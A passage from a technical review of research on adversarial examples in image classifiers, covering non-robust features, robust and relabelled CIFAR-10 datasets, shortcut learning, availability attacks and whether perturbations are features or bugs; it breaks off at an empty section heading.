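If the two features err independently, the most accurate classifier follows the texture whenever they disagree. It is right 99% of the time on ordinary images and never under attack. A classifier that relied on the outline would be right 90% of the time in both cases. Standard training still favors the texture, because its loss depends only on how well the features predict the labels, while adversarial training favors the outline. Whether a feature is robust also depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker could change each number by only 0.05, the texture would keep a usefulness of 0.48 and would count as robust.

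Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives the general rule for features that are weighted sums of the input. With weights $a$ and budget $\epsilon$, the usefulness under attack is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The denominator $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum across the data. The numerator $\|a\|_*$ is the most that a perturbation of size one can change the sum. For an L-infinity budget, this is the total of the absolute weights. A feature is therefore fragile when the attacker can change it by a large amount relative to how much it varies in the data.

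A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues thought that judging features one at a time might be too simple, since combinations of features are often the most informative. If two classes form concentric circles, neither coordinate alone predicts the class, but the distance from the centre predicts it perfectly. The paper's definition of a feature covers this case because it allows any function of the input, including that distance.

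### The robust and non-robust datasets

Nobody can list every function of 3,072 pixel values, so Ilyas and colleagues let a trained network pick out the features. The last layer of a deep network is a linear classifier, and they treat the numbers that enter it, called the representation, as the features the network uses. They built their robust dataset from CIFAR-10 in four steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially, with an L2 budget of 0.5.
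2. Take a training image $x$ and compute its representation $g(x)$.
3. Pick another training image at random and change its pixels by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps of length 0.1, to bring its representation as close as possible to $g(x)$.
4. Save the altered image with the label of $x$.

The starting image is random, so what remains of it has no connection with the new label on average. Only the patterns that the robust network uses should still predict the label. This assumes that the gradient steps leave all other patterns unchanged, which the researchers could not check directly. The finished images look to a person like members of the labelled class. A NeurIPS reviewer thought they looked more typical of their classes than the original photographs did.

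For the non-robust dataset, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the steps with an ordinarily trained network. These images still look mostly like their starting images, so one labeled "frog" may look like a ship. The researchers then trained a new network on each dataset in the standard way and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
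|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust dataset | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Non-robust dataset | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust dataset produced a network that withstood nearly half the attacks at the smaller budget, although its training included no adversarial examples. Training on the non-robust dataset gave slightly better clean accuracy, even though most of its images look mislabelled, but almost no robustness. The results were similar when the new network had a different architecture from the one that supplied the features, so the images can't simply encode the first network's weights. Starting from random noise instead of photographs barely changed clean accuracy for the robust dataset (84.10%) but cut it to 45.60% for the non-robust dataset.

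The network trained on the robust dataset was still much less robust than an adversarially trained one. At a budget of 0.25, its robust accuracy was 77.33% on its training images, 62.49% on new images made in the same way, and about 48% on ordinary test images. Ilyas and colleagues therefore attribute this shortfall partly to overfitting and partly to the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images.

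Later tests with AutoAttack lowered the figures. Ilyas and colleagues had used up to 2,500 steps of projected gradient descent and a second loss function, and saw little change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, rebuilt the dataset and measured a robust accuracy of about 19% at an L2 budget of 0.5, and about 12% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, made an L-infinity version and trained two small networks on it. Both scored below 1% at 4/255. The networks resisted the part of AutoAttack that uses the ordinary loss but failed against the other parts. Tsilivis and colleagues concluded that overconfidence had made the gradients vanish, which is a form of gradient masking.

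The results disagree partly because the researchers trained their networks differently. Tsilivis and colleagues used no random flips or crops, and when Li and colleagues also left these out, their L-infinity figure fell from 12.37% to 4.27%. Some robustness remains under a stronger attack, but it depends heavily on ordinary training choices.

The shortfall also grows with the perturbation budget. Crawford and colleagues trained a network on an L-infinity version of the dataset, and its robust accuracy was 42.2% at 3/255, against 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 its accuracy was only 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. To find out why, they built another dataset from the first network's representation. The new images looked like their starting images, as in the non-robust dataset, which suggests that the network was again using fragile patterns. Crawford and colleagues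 argue that robust patterns contain fragile ones, so a network can learn the fragile parts even from images made by a robust model. If so, the robust dataset never fully separated the two kinds of feature.

### Training on relabelled adversarial examples

The other two datasets don't rely on such a separation. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image, then altered the image towards that class with 100 steps of projected gradient descent against an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, using an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. They saved the altered image with the target class as its label. They chose the targets at random for one dataset. For the other, they used the next class in the list, returning to the first class after the last, so all the planes were labelled "car" and all the cats "deer".

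To a person, the images in both datasets are nearly identical to the originals, and the labels look wrong. New networks trained on them in the standard way nevertheless had the following accuracies on original test images with correct labels:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial examples, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
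| Adversarial examples, fixed-rule targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. Results on Restricted ImageNet are harder to judge because it gathers 203 ImageNet classes into nine groups, and 118 of those classes are kinds of dog. Unless the researchers balanced the groups, always answering "dog" would be right about 58% of the time. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, the random-target network scored 55% and the fixed-rule network 44%. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4% respectively, so the fixed-rule result varies more between laboratories but stays well above chance.

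Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain why these scores count against the view that perturbations only exploit errors in a model. Suppose the first network had used a pattern that predicts nothing in natural photographs. An attacker could use that pattern to change the network's answer, and a second network trained on the relabelled images would learn to associate the pattern with the target class. But the pattern would not help on natural photographs, so the second network should score about 10% on them. It scored higher, so at least some of the perturbations contained patterns that help to classify unaltered images.

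The random-target dataset leaves a gap in this argument, because the perturbations might also slightly strengthen visible features. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attack can change by at most 0.1. Random relabelling makes the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ zero. The attack then moves the feature by 0.1 towards the target, which raises the average to 0.1. A network could learn from this weak correlation and classify normal cats and dogs correctly, even though the feature is robust.

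In the two-class example, the fixed rule labels every cat "dog" and every dog "cat". The average starts at −1, and the attack can raise it only to −0.9. A network that learns the visible feature will therefore associate it with the wrong class and misclassify ordinary photographs. Since learning visible features lowers the test score, the 43.7% must come from features that the attack reversed. The fixed-rule dataset is thus the better test, despite its lower accuracy.

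Ilyas and colleagues also found that the fixed-rule network applied the rule to 16.2% of ordinary photographs, for example by calling a plane a car. When they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, a new network trained on the resulting images gave the class dictated by the rule 65.5% of the time and the true class only 5.8%. The account predicts this result, because the attack could reverse few of the robust network's features, so the visible ones determined the answer. Training on the random-target dataset made with the same robust network gave 25.2% accuracy, which is above chance and fits the concern about visible features leaking in.

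Ilyas and colleagues give no robust accuracy for networks trained on the relabelled images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, which repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of medical images with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Their networks averaged 59.24% accuracy across nine classes of tissue image, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on a two-class pneumonia task, where guessing gives 50%. No network kept more than 0.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network that had learned mainly from leaked visible features should have kept more, so this result is some evidence that these networks used fragile patterns. The fixed-rule version of the experiment would have tested this directly, but they didn't run it.

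### Goh's two constructions

Goh looked for useful, non-robust features in a simpler setting, because none of these experiments shows what one looks like. He used the principal directions of the CIFAR-10 truck and frog images as linear features. The directions that capture fine, rapidly changing detail were less robust and less useful than the others. No single direction was clearly both useful and non-robust, but he could build features that were by combining directions.

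In one construction, Goh discarded every direction above a certain robustness, chose the sign of each remaining direction to agree with the label, and summed them into one feature. If 100 uncorrelated features each have a correlation of 0.05 with the label, their sum has a correlation of 0.5, because the signal grows with the number of features and the noise only with its square root. An attacker can change all the features at once, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples. Goh considers this construction closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

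His other construction mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. It combines, in equal parts, the outline from the earlier example and a faint pattern that varies as little as the texture did but is unrelated to the label. The mixture's usefulness is 0.57 on ordinary images and −0.99 under attack, so it meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. But all its predictive power comes from the outline, which the attacker can barely change. A feature can therefore meet the definition even when its fragile part predicts nothing.

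Ilyas and colleagues accept this criticism of the definition, but their fixed-rule experiment rules out such mixtures as the explanation for its result. If the network had learned from such mixtures, the attack would have reversed only the useless part and left the outline tied to the wrong label, so a network trained on these images would fail on ordinary ones. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition can express. Goh says that finding a definition that separates the two cases is an open problem.

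### Why perturbations transfer

On this account, adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on similar data learn some of the same fragile patterns, even if their designs differ. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each on the fixed-rule adversarial examples made against a ResNet-50 and used its accuracy on ordinary test images to measure how well that architecture learns the ResNet-50's fragile features. They also trained each architecture normally and counted how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled it. The architectures that learned more from the perturbations were also easier to fool. The relation held when a transfer counted only if the second network gave the attacker's chosen class, which is a closer test of whether both networks respond to the same pattern.

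Five architectures are a small sample, and a general similarity to the ResNet-50 could raise both measurements. Still, the prediction was specific enough that the results could have contradicted it. The link also appears in adversarial examples that don't transfer. Preetum Nakkiran designed such examples, and a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about ordinary images.

### When the attacker's metric and the data disagree

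Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a mathematical model in which they could calculate how fragile a feature is. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input comes from a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The classifier estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the training data most probable, and then predicts the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which the data vary little, because a small difference between the classes is easier to detect there, whereas an L2 budget limits changes equally in every direction.

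For example, suppose inputs vary along two directions, one wide and one narrow. In the wide direction, the class means are at +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1. In the narrow direction, they are at +0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that gives the wide direction a weight of 1 and the narrow one a weight of 20 is 98.7% accurate, but an input at the centre of its class is only 0.25 from the boundary in L2 distance. If the classifier used only the wide direction, that distance would be 1 and the accuracy would be 84.1%.

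Ilyas and colleagues proved how this mismatch adds to the loss under attack. Let $v_i$ be the variance in direction $i$, $d$ the number of directions, and $C$ a penalty on larger perturbations. The added loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(1 + \frac{1}{C v_i - 1}\right)^2 - d$$

For a fixed total variance, the added loss is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction, which makes the distance measure defined by the data proportional to the attacker's. With variances of 1 and 0.01 and a penalty of 200, the added loss is 3.01. Splitting the same total variance equally between the two directions reduces it to 0.04.

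Adversarial training in this model leaves the estimated means alone and changes the covariance. For small budgets, it replaces each variance $v$ by

$$v_r = \frac{v}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{v}{\lambda} + \frac{v^2}{4}}$$

where $\lambda$ becomes smaller as the budget grows. If $1/\lambda$ is 0.25, the variances of 1 and 0.01 become about 1.46 and 0.31. The two weights are then nearly equal, at 0.69 and 0.66. The distance from a class centre to the boundary rises from 0.25 to 0.86, and accuracy falls from 98.7% to 88.2%. The classifier has given up some of the narrow direction's predictive value because the attacker can easily exploit it.

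The same change reduces the angle between the gradient and the line joining the two class means from 76 degrees to 32. Ilyas and colleagues proved a related result for the worst case over all possible means. They suggest it as one reason the gradients of robust image classifiers look more meaningful to people.

The Gaussian model connects the feature account with the geometric one. Tanay and Griffin, in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had proposed that the boundary between classes can lie very close to the data where it extends beyond the surface that the data occupy, and attributed this to overfitting. In the Gaussian model, the classifier is sensitive to a direction in which the data hardly vary because that direction also predicts the label. The sensitivity therefore comes from learning the data correctly, and more training data would not remove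 it.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to photographs, and one NeurIPS reviewer raised the same question about such a simple setting. The attacker in these proofs tries to make an input improbable for its own class by pushing it further from the class mean, without aiming for the other class. Gaussian data can also behave differently from images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a classifier for two Gaussian classes can reach perfect accuracy on unperturbed inputs after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker, even when the attack leaves almost all the data effectively mislabelled, but this doesn't happen with CIFAR-10.

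A useful but non-robust feature does not always create a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues give an example of two classes that a classifier could separate perfectly and robustly, but standard training finds an equally accurate boundary where small changes to the input can flip the prediction.

### The limits of the claim

Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples, including Nakkiran's, come from faults in a model, such as overfitting. They also don't claim that the data alone are responsible. A dataset may contain useful, non-robust features that not every model learns, and perhaps only certain architectures can learn the ones that cause adversarial examples.

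They do claim that repairing faults in models will not be enough while training rewards any pattern that predicts the label. The fixed-rule experiment supports this directly. They also use the robust dataset to argue that no standard ingredient of training, such as the network design or the optimization method, makes networks fragile on every dataset. The later attacks weaken that second argument, because networks trained on the robust dataset were also fragile, though somewhat less so.

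## Whether non-robust features are shortcuts in the ordinary sense

In these experiments, networks learned from patterns that predict the label but that no person would use. Researchers already knew of a more familiar version of this behaviour, called shortcut learning, in which a network may recognise cows by the grass they stand on, then fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. If non-robust features are shortcuts of this kind, methods for finding and removing shortcuts might also help against adversarial examples.

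### The definition and the test

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data similar to the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the first test, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The training data don't favour any of these rules over the others, so people have to decide which one they intended.

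Non-robust features meet the first half of this test by definition, since they predict the label on ordinary test data. They meet the second half if adversarial images count as the changed data. Geirhos and colleagues include fine patterns almost invisible to the human eye among their examples of shortcut features.

But grass can mislead a network without an attacker, as in an ordinary photo of a cow on a beach. A non-robust feature usually misleads a network only when an attacker changes thousands of pixel values in a coordinated way. The usual attack, which changes each value by at most eight brightness levels, also cannot turn grass into sand. Grass is therefore a robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, even though it is a poor guide to what a cow is.

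A fragile pattern need not be a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, calls a correlation spurious if it links the label to something irrelevant to the intended task. The fine texture of a cat's fur may be faint enough for an attacker to reverse, but it is part of the cat and therefore relevant to the label. A faint trace left by the camera that took most of the cat photographs would be spurious. Ilyas and colleagues showed that perturbations contain predictive patterns, but not whether those patterns are more like the fur texture or the camera trace.

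The survey also distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water, from those that arise from how a dataset was collected, such as a photographer's signature on every picture of one class. Networks trained on the relabelled images scored well above chance on the separately collected CIFAR-10.1, so at least some of the patterns they learned are not specific to one round of data collection.

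### Superficial correlations and distribution shift

In a comment on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued that natural failures and adversarial examples have the same explanation. They saw the paper's hypothesis as a special case of a principle already familiar from research on distribution shift, that models fail on changed data because they rely on superficial correlations. Fog might disrupt those correlations by accident, while an attacker looks for the most damaging disruption. On this view, adversarial examples are unsurprising, because a model that does badly whenever conditions change will always have errors for an attacker to find.

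Hendrycks and Gilmer's evidence included experiments without an attacker. In one, researchers filtered photographs to keep only the finest detail. The results looked plain grey to a person, but networks trained and tested on them classified 50% correctly among ImageNet's thousand classes. In another, researchers added regular wave patterns to test images. Ordinarily trained networks withstood broad, gradual waves but not finer ones. Adversarial training made networks better at withstanding the finer waves but worse at withstanding the broad ones. It also lowered accuracy on images with fog, another gradual change, from 85.7% to 55.3%. Hendrycks and Gilmer concluded that adversarial training doesn't make networks robust in general and only biases them towards different superficial patterns.

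In their argument, "shortcut" and "out of distribution" describe the same failure. "Shortcut" refers to the rule the network has learned, and "out of distribution" refers to an input on which that rule fails. Such an input can be a rare combination of familiar things, like a cow on a beach. The manifold account uses "out of distribution" differently, for inputs on which the network errs because training taught it nothing about them. An adversarial image may instead be like the cow on the beach, combining the visible shape of a cat with a faint pattern that usually goes with dogs. The network then errs because it has learned to associate that pattern with dogs.

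Engstrom and colleagues agreed with much of this. They welcomed the result on fine detail as more evidence that networks use patterns people can't understand, and accepted that norm-limited perturbations are a very small part of what a model should withstand. But they pointed out that their explanation of sensitivity to noise was not the usual one. On their account, greater accuracy alone would not remove the sensitivity, whereas most researchers had attributed it to a flaw that better models would fix, such as a decision boundary too close to the data.

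The combined account is broad but vague, since it gives no way to tell in advance which correlations are superficial. It also leaves out adversarial examples like Nakkiran's, which come from faults in a model. Even if both kinds of failure come from superficial correlations, the result with fog suggests that removing one correlation won't necessarily protect a network when another changes.

### Patterns tied to one way of training

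Li and colleagues argued that a real feature should be useful to more than one kind of training. A meaningless mark can predict the label if someone adds it to every training image of a class, so in their view predictive power alone proves little. They compared ordinary supervised training, which uses labels, with three self-supervised methods, which learn from images alone:

- In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image and different representations to different images.
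- In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches of an image.
- A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from an image.

After self-supervised training, they used labels to fit a linear classifier to the network's representation. They applied all four methods to robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, built the same way as those of Ilyas and colleagues. For each method, they divided the resulting accuracy by the method's accuracy with ordinary training images, then took the lowest of the four ratios as their measure of usefulness.

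The lowest ratio was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. For contrastive learning alone, the ratios were 0.791 and 0.433. By contrast, the two datasets had been about equally useful in the supervised experiments of Ilyas and colleagues.

Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from the self-supervised networks and trained new networks on them, with the following accuracies:

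| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked modelling | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked modelling | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

Random guessing would give 10%. Each self-supervised method learned most from features from its own kind of network, although contrastive learning got almost as much from the masked-modelling features as masked modelling did. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same.

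Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training rather than real features. They were also sceptical about the robust dataset. Of the four kinds of network they trained on a version of it, the least robust had only 0.23% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255.

These results are good evidence that different training methods lead networks to rely on different fragile patterns, but weaker evidence that the patterns aren't real. An image labelled "frog" in the non-robust dataset may look like a ship. A self-supervised network is trained without the label, so it learns mainly to represent the ship. If its task is to fill in missing patches, training does little to preserve a pattern too faint to affect the result. The linear classifier then has to find the frog pattern in a representation that may have lost most of it. The robust dataset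 is much easier because its images visibly match their labels. A low score on the non-robust dataset may therefore mean only that a method discards faint patterns, and the fixed-rule experiment showed that such patterns can help classify ordinary photographs.

The separation between training methods is also a matter of degree. When Li and colleagues attacked images using the contrastive training objective, classification accuracy fell only from 78.51% to 70.31%. When the attack left out two parts of that objective, the random alterations of the image and a small extra network that the classifier doesn't use, accuracy fell to 59.76%. A simpler attack, which pushed the image's representation as far as possible from where it started, lowered accuracy to 33.20%. Attacking the classification loss directly lowered it to 0.78%.

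### Networks adopt shortcuts that people cannot see

A network sometimes relies on a pattern that no person would notice instead of the visible content of an image. The clearest evidence comes from availability attacks, in which someone makes imperceptible changes to training images so that a network trained on them does badly on unaltered images. People could use such an attack to stop companies from training face-recognition systems on their photographs.

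Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, fitted a linear classifier to the perturbations from four of these attacks, without the images, labelling each perturbation with the class of its image. The classifier fitted between 91.5% and 100% of them correctly, depending on the attack, compared with 49.9% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The perturbations therefore gave a network a much simpler way to predict the label than the photographs did.

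To test whether this simplicity was enough, Yu and colleagues made perturbations unrelated to photographs. They assigned each class a random corner of a high-dimensional cube and drew random points around it. They turned each point into a mosaic of 8×8-pixel patches and scaled it down until the typical change was about six brightness levels. After training on CIFAR-10 images with these mosaics added, a ResNet-18 classified only 13.54% of ordinary test images correctly, down from 94.69%. The network had learned almost nothing useful about the animals and vehicles, although they were still plainly visible in the training images.

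The patches were necessary. When Yu and colleagues instead gave each pixel its own random value, networks trained with the usual random crops and flips still did well on ordinary test images. A pattern has to survive cropping and flipping for a network to rely on it. Adding altered images to ordinary ones didn't improve accuracy either. A network trained with 80% of its images altered reached 86.3%, compared with 86.5% for one trained on only the 20% that were unaltered.

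A network may need very few examples to learn such a pattern. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few images from one class in training sets of at least 50,000 images. With one of their random patterns, altering one to three images made networks noticeably more likely to predict that class when the pattern appeared. The patterns were visible, so this is only indirect evidence about imperceptible ones. But networks generally learned patterns spread across the whole image more easily than small local ones, and adversarial perturbations are usually spread out too.

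The mosaics show that a network will learn an imperceptible shortcut if that shortcut predicts the training labels almost perfectly. Ordinary photographs probably contain no imperceptible pattern that predicts labels so well, so the experiment can't show how much networks normally rely on faint patterns.

Another result from Yu and colleagues is more informative about ordinary photographs. When the altered training images were adversarial examples with their original, correct labels, accuracy on ordinary test images fell to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The network probably learned to associate faint dog patterns in the altered cat pictures with "cat", and then misclassified ordinary dog pictures because they contain the same patterns. If the patterns had been meaningless, accuracy should not have fallen below chance.

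### Adversarial training and backgrounds

If reliance on shortcuts causes adversarial examples, then a more robust network should rely on shortcuts less. *CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) states a general version of the premise, attributing adversarial vulnerability to networks' focus on spurious correlations. It divides the causes of an image into content, which determines the label, and style, which doesn't. In its model, content and style are independent, but both affect the image, so for a given image, knowing the style gives some information about the label. A network can learn to use that information, and an attacker can then exploit that reliance.

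They proposed a form of adversarial training with a second classifier, which predicts the label from the part of the network's representation that stands for style. They trained this classifier to label both attacked and ordinary images correctly. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the method raised the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training from 49.58% to 51.56%, and that of TRADES, a variant, from 52.46% to 54.09%.

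These gains are small, and they come on top of adversarial training. The method also makes predictions from style more stable rather than removing them, so it doesn't show what would happen if the network stopped using style. The robust dataset of Ilyas and colleagues came closer to testing that, and networks trained on it were still fragile under AutoAttack.

By contrast, *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, NeurIPS 2022) found that adversarial training often makes networks rely more on backgrounds. The earlier example of an image with an outline and a texture shows how this can happen. Suppose the image has a third number for its background, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, and suppose errors in the three numbers are independent.

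| Classifier | Accuracy in familiar places | Accuracy under attack in familiar places | Accuracy when the background matches the label half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate without an attack | 99.4% | at most 95% | 94.5% |
| Most accurate under attack | 95% | 95% | 50% |

With a budget of 0.2, the attacker can reverse the texture number but not the outline or background numbers. The best defence is therefore to rely on the background, which is more reliable than the outline as long as the animals stay in their usual surroundings.

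Moayeri and colleagues analysed the same effect in linear regression. In their model, core features determine the outcome, and spurious features are only correlated with the core ones. For a model with weights $\theta$, the average loss under an attack with budget $\epsilon$ is

$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(c_1\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the average squared error without an attack, $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$. The term $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$ is the most the attacker can change the prediction. For an L2 budget, $\|\theta\|_q$ is the L2 norm of the weight vector.

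Suppose one core feature and three spurious ones are almost interchangeable. A weight of 1 on the core feature gives a weight vector of length 1, while a weight of 0.25 on each of the four gives nearly the same predictions with a length of 0.5. Using the spurious features therefore halves the attacker's influence under an L2 budget. For an L-infinity budget, $\|\theta\|_q$ is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases, so spreading the weight doesn't help. Spurious features can still help against an L-infinity attack if they vary on a larger scale than the core ones, because a feature three times as large needs only a third of the weight.

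Experiments on photographs gave similar results. Moayeri and colleagues compared ordinary networks with twenty adversarially trained ones, ten trained with L2 budgets and ten with L-infinity budgets. On ImageNet-9, they measured how much accuracy fell when objects appeared on random backgrounds instead of backgrounds from their own class. Accuracy fell more in nine of the L2 networks and five of the L-infinity networks than in their ordinary counterparts. In one L2 network, it fell by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% in the ordinary counterpart.

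On Waterbirds, where the test images show land birds over water and water birds over land, all ten L2 networks and six of the ten L-infinity networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary networks. The effect is clear for L2 training, but the evidence for L-infinity training is weak because only five or six networks out of ten showed it, although the differences tended to grow with the perturbation budget.

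Adversarially trained networks also did worse on ObjectNet than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in unusual settings and positions. The networks did no worse than predicted on ImageNet-C, where noise, blur and similar corruptions affect both object and background. These results fit the idea that the networks rely more on backgrounds, but ObjectNet also varies viewpoint and object rotation, so backgrounds may not be the whole explanation.

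In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues found that deliberately adding a shortcut can make a network harder to attack. They slightly strengthened the red in most images of five CIFAR-10 classes and the green in most images of the other five, and reversed the colours in the remaining images. The more reliably the colour indicated the group of classes, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test images had the same colour pattern.

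Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that these shortcuts may differ from the ones other researchers blame for adversarial examples. The two kinds may differ mainly in size. An attacker can reverse a faint pattern within the perturbation budget but can't replace a whole background, so adversarial training teaches a network to rely less on faint patterns and more on large ones, whether or not the large ones belong to the object.

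## Which adversarial examples carry features and which are bugs

The fixed-rule experiment showed that at least some adversarial perturbations carry patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs. It didn't show how many do, or whether an attacker could find perturbations that carry none. The proportion matters for recovering the correct label, because small image shifts and second networks should undo only the perturbations that exploit one model's quirks.

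### Visible cues in the relabelled images

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the suspected leakage of visible features into the random-target dataset. To get features that were certainly robust, he trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and took its ten weighted sums, one per class. He could confirm by calculation, without running an attack, that they were robust to an L2 budget of 0.25. He then trained a linear classifier on only those ten numbers for each relabelled image and tested it on ordinary photographs.

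Goh's linear classifier was right 23.5% of the time when trained on the random-target dataset. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues reported 63.3% for this dataset on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet. Guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10%, so visible cues could account for 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter. The true share may be larger, because Goh tried only linear features and a deep network can use more complicated ones.

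The same test gave 6.81% on the fixed-rule dataset, which is below chance, as we would expect if the visible features point to the wrong class. Goh found no leakage in that dataset and thought it plausible that fragile patterns produce most of its 44%. Engstrom and colleagues called leakage a valid concern and said it was one of their main reasons for making the fixed-rule dataset. The objection therefore weakens results that rest only on random targets, such as the medical-image experiments of Mouton and colleagues, but it does not weaken the main claim.

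### Adversarial examples built to carry no features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make perturbations that fool one network and contain nothing another network would recognise. He trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, and then ten more that differed only in their random starting weights. His attack changes the image $x$ to minimise

$$L(f, x, y_{target}) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right]$$

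The first term falls as the attacked network $f$ becomes more confident in the wrong class. The second, averaged over the ten other networks $f_i$, falls as they become more confident in the correct class $y$. If all eleven networks have learned the same faint dog pattern, adding it to a cat picture lowers the first term but raises the second, so the attack gains little by using it.

Nakkiran tested the results on newly trained networks outside the ten and counted a transfer only if the new network predicted the attacker's chosen class. He also repeated the fixed-rule experiment, in which every image gets the label of the next class in the list.

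| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network | Accuracy after retraining, true classes | Accuracy after retraining, shifted classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

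A network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned the shifted rule from the visible content, so it classified planes as cars. It learned almost nothing that helped it predict the true classes.

This retraining result is slightly less decisive than it looks. The second term of the attack also strengthens patterns of the original class, and under the fixed rule those patterns are all paired with the wrong label, so they could outweigh a weak pattern of the target class. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with both kinds of label and got 7.8% for the fixed rule and 11.3% for random targets. The random-target figure is better evidence because the original class has no connection with the new label, so any leftover pattern of the target class should have helped. The network still did barely better than guessing.

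Nakkiran also built a dataset that he argues contains no fragile patterns to exploit. Each image is all black or all white, apart from a little random noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands any L-infinity perturbation up to 0.9. But after a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, perturbations of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data and became fragile later, as it bent its decision boundary around individual images to fit their wrong labels.

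Bugs therefore exist, and at the usual CIFAR-10 budget an attacker who looks for them can find one for nearly every image. This doesn't show that ordinary attacks find them. Nakkiran needed ten extra networks and an added term to keep the shared patterns out, and without that term about half of the examples transferred. He concludes that ordinary projected gradient descent finds features. Engstrom and colleagues observed that networks trained on the black and white images stay robust if there is no label noise or overfitting, and took this as further evidence that the dataset matters.

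### How the mix changes with the budget

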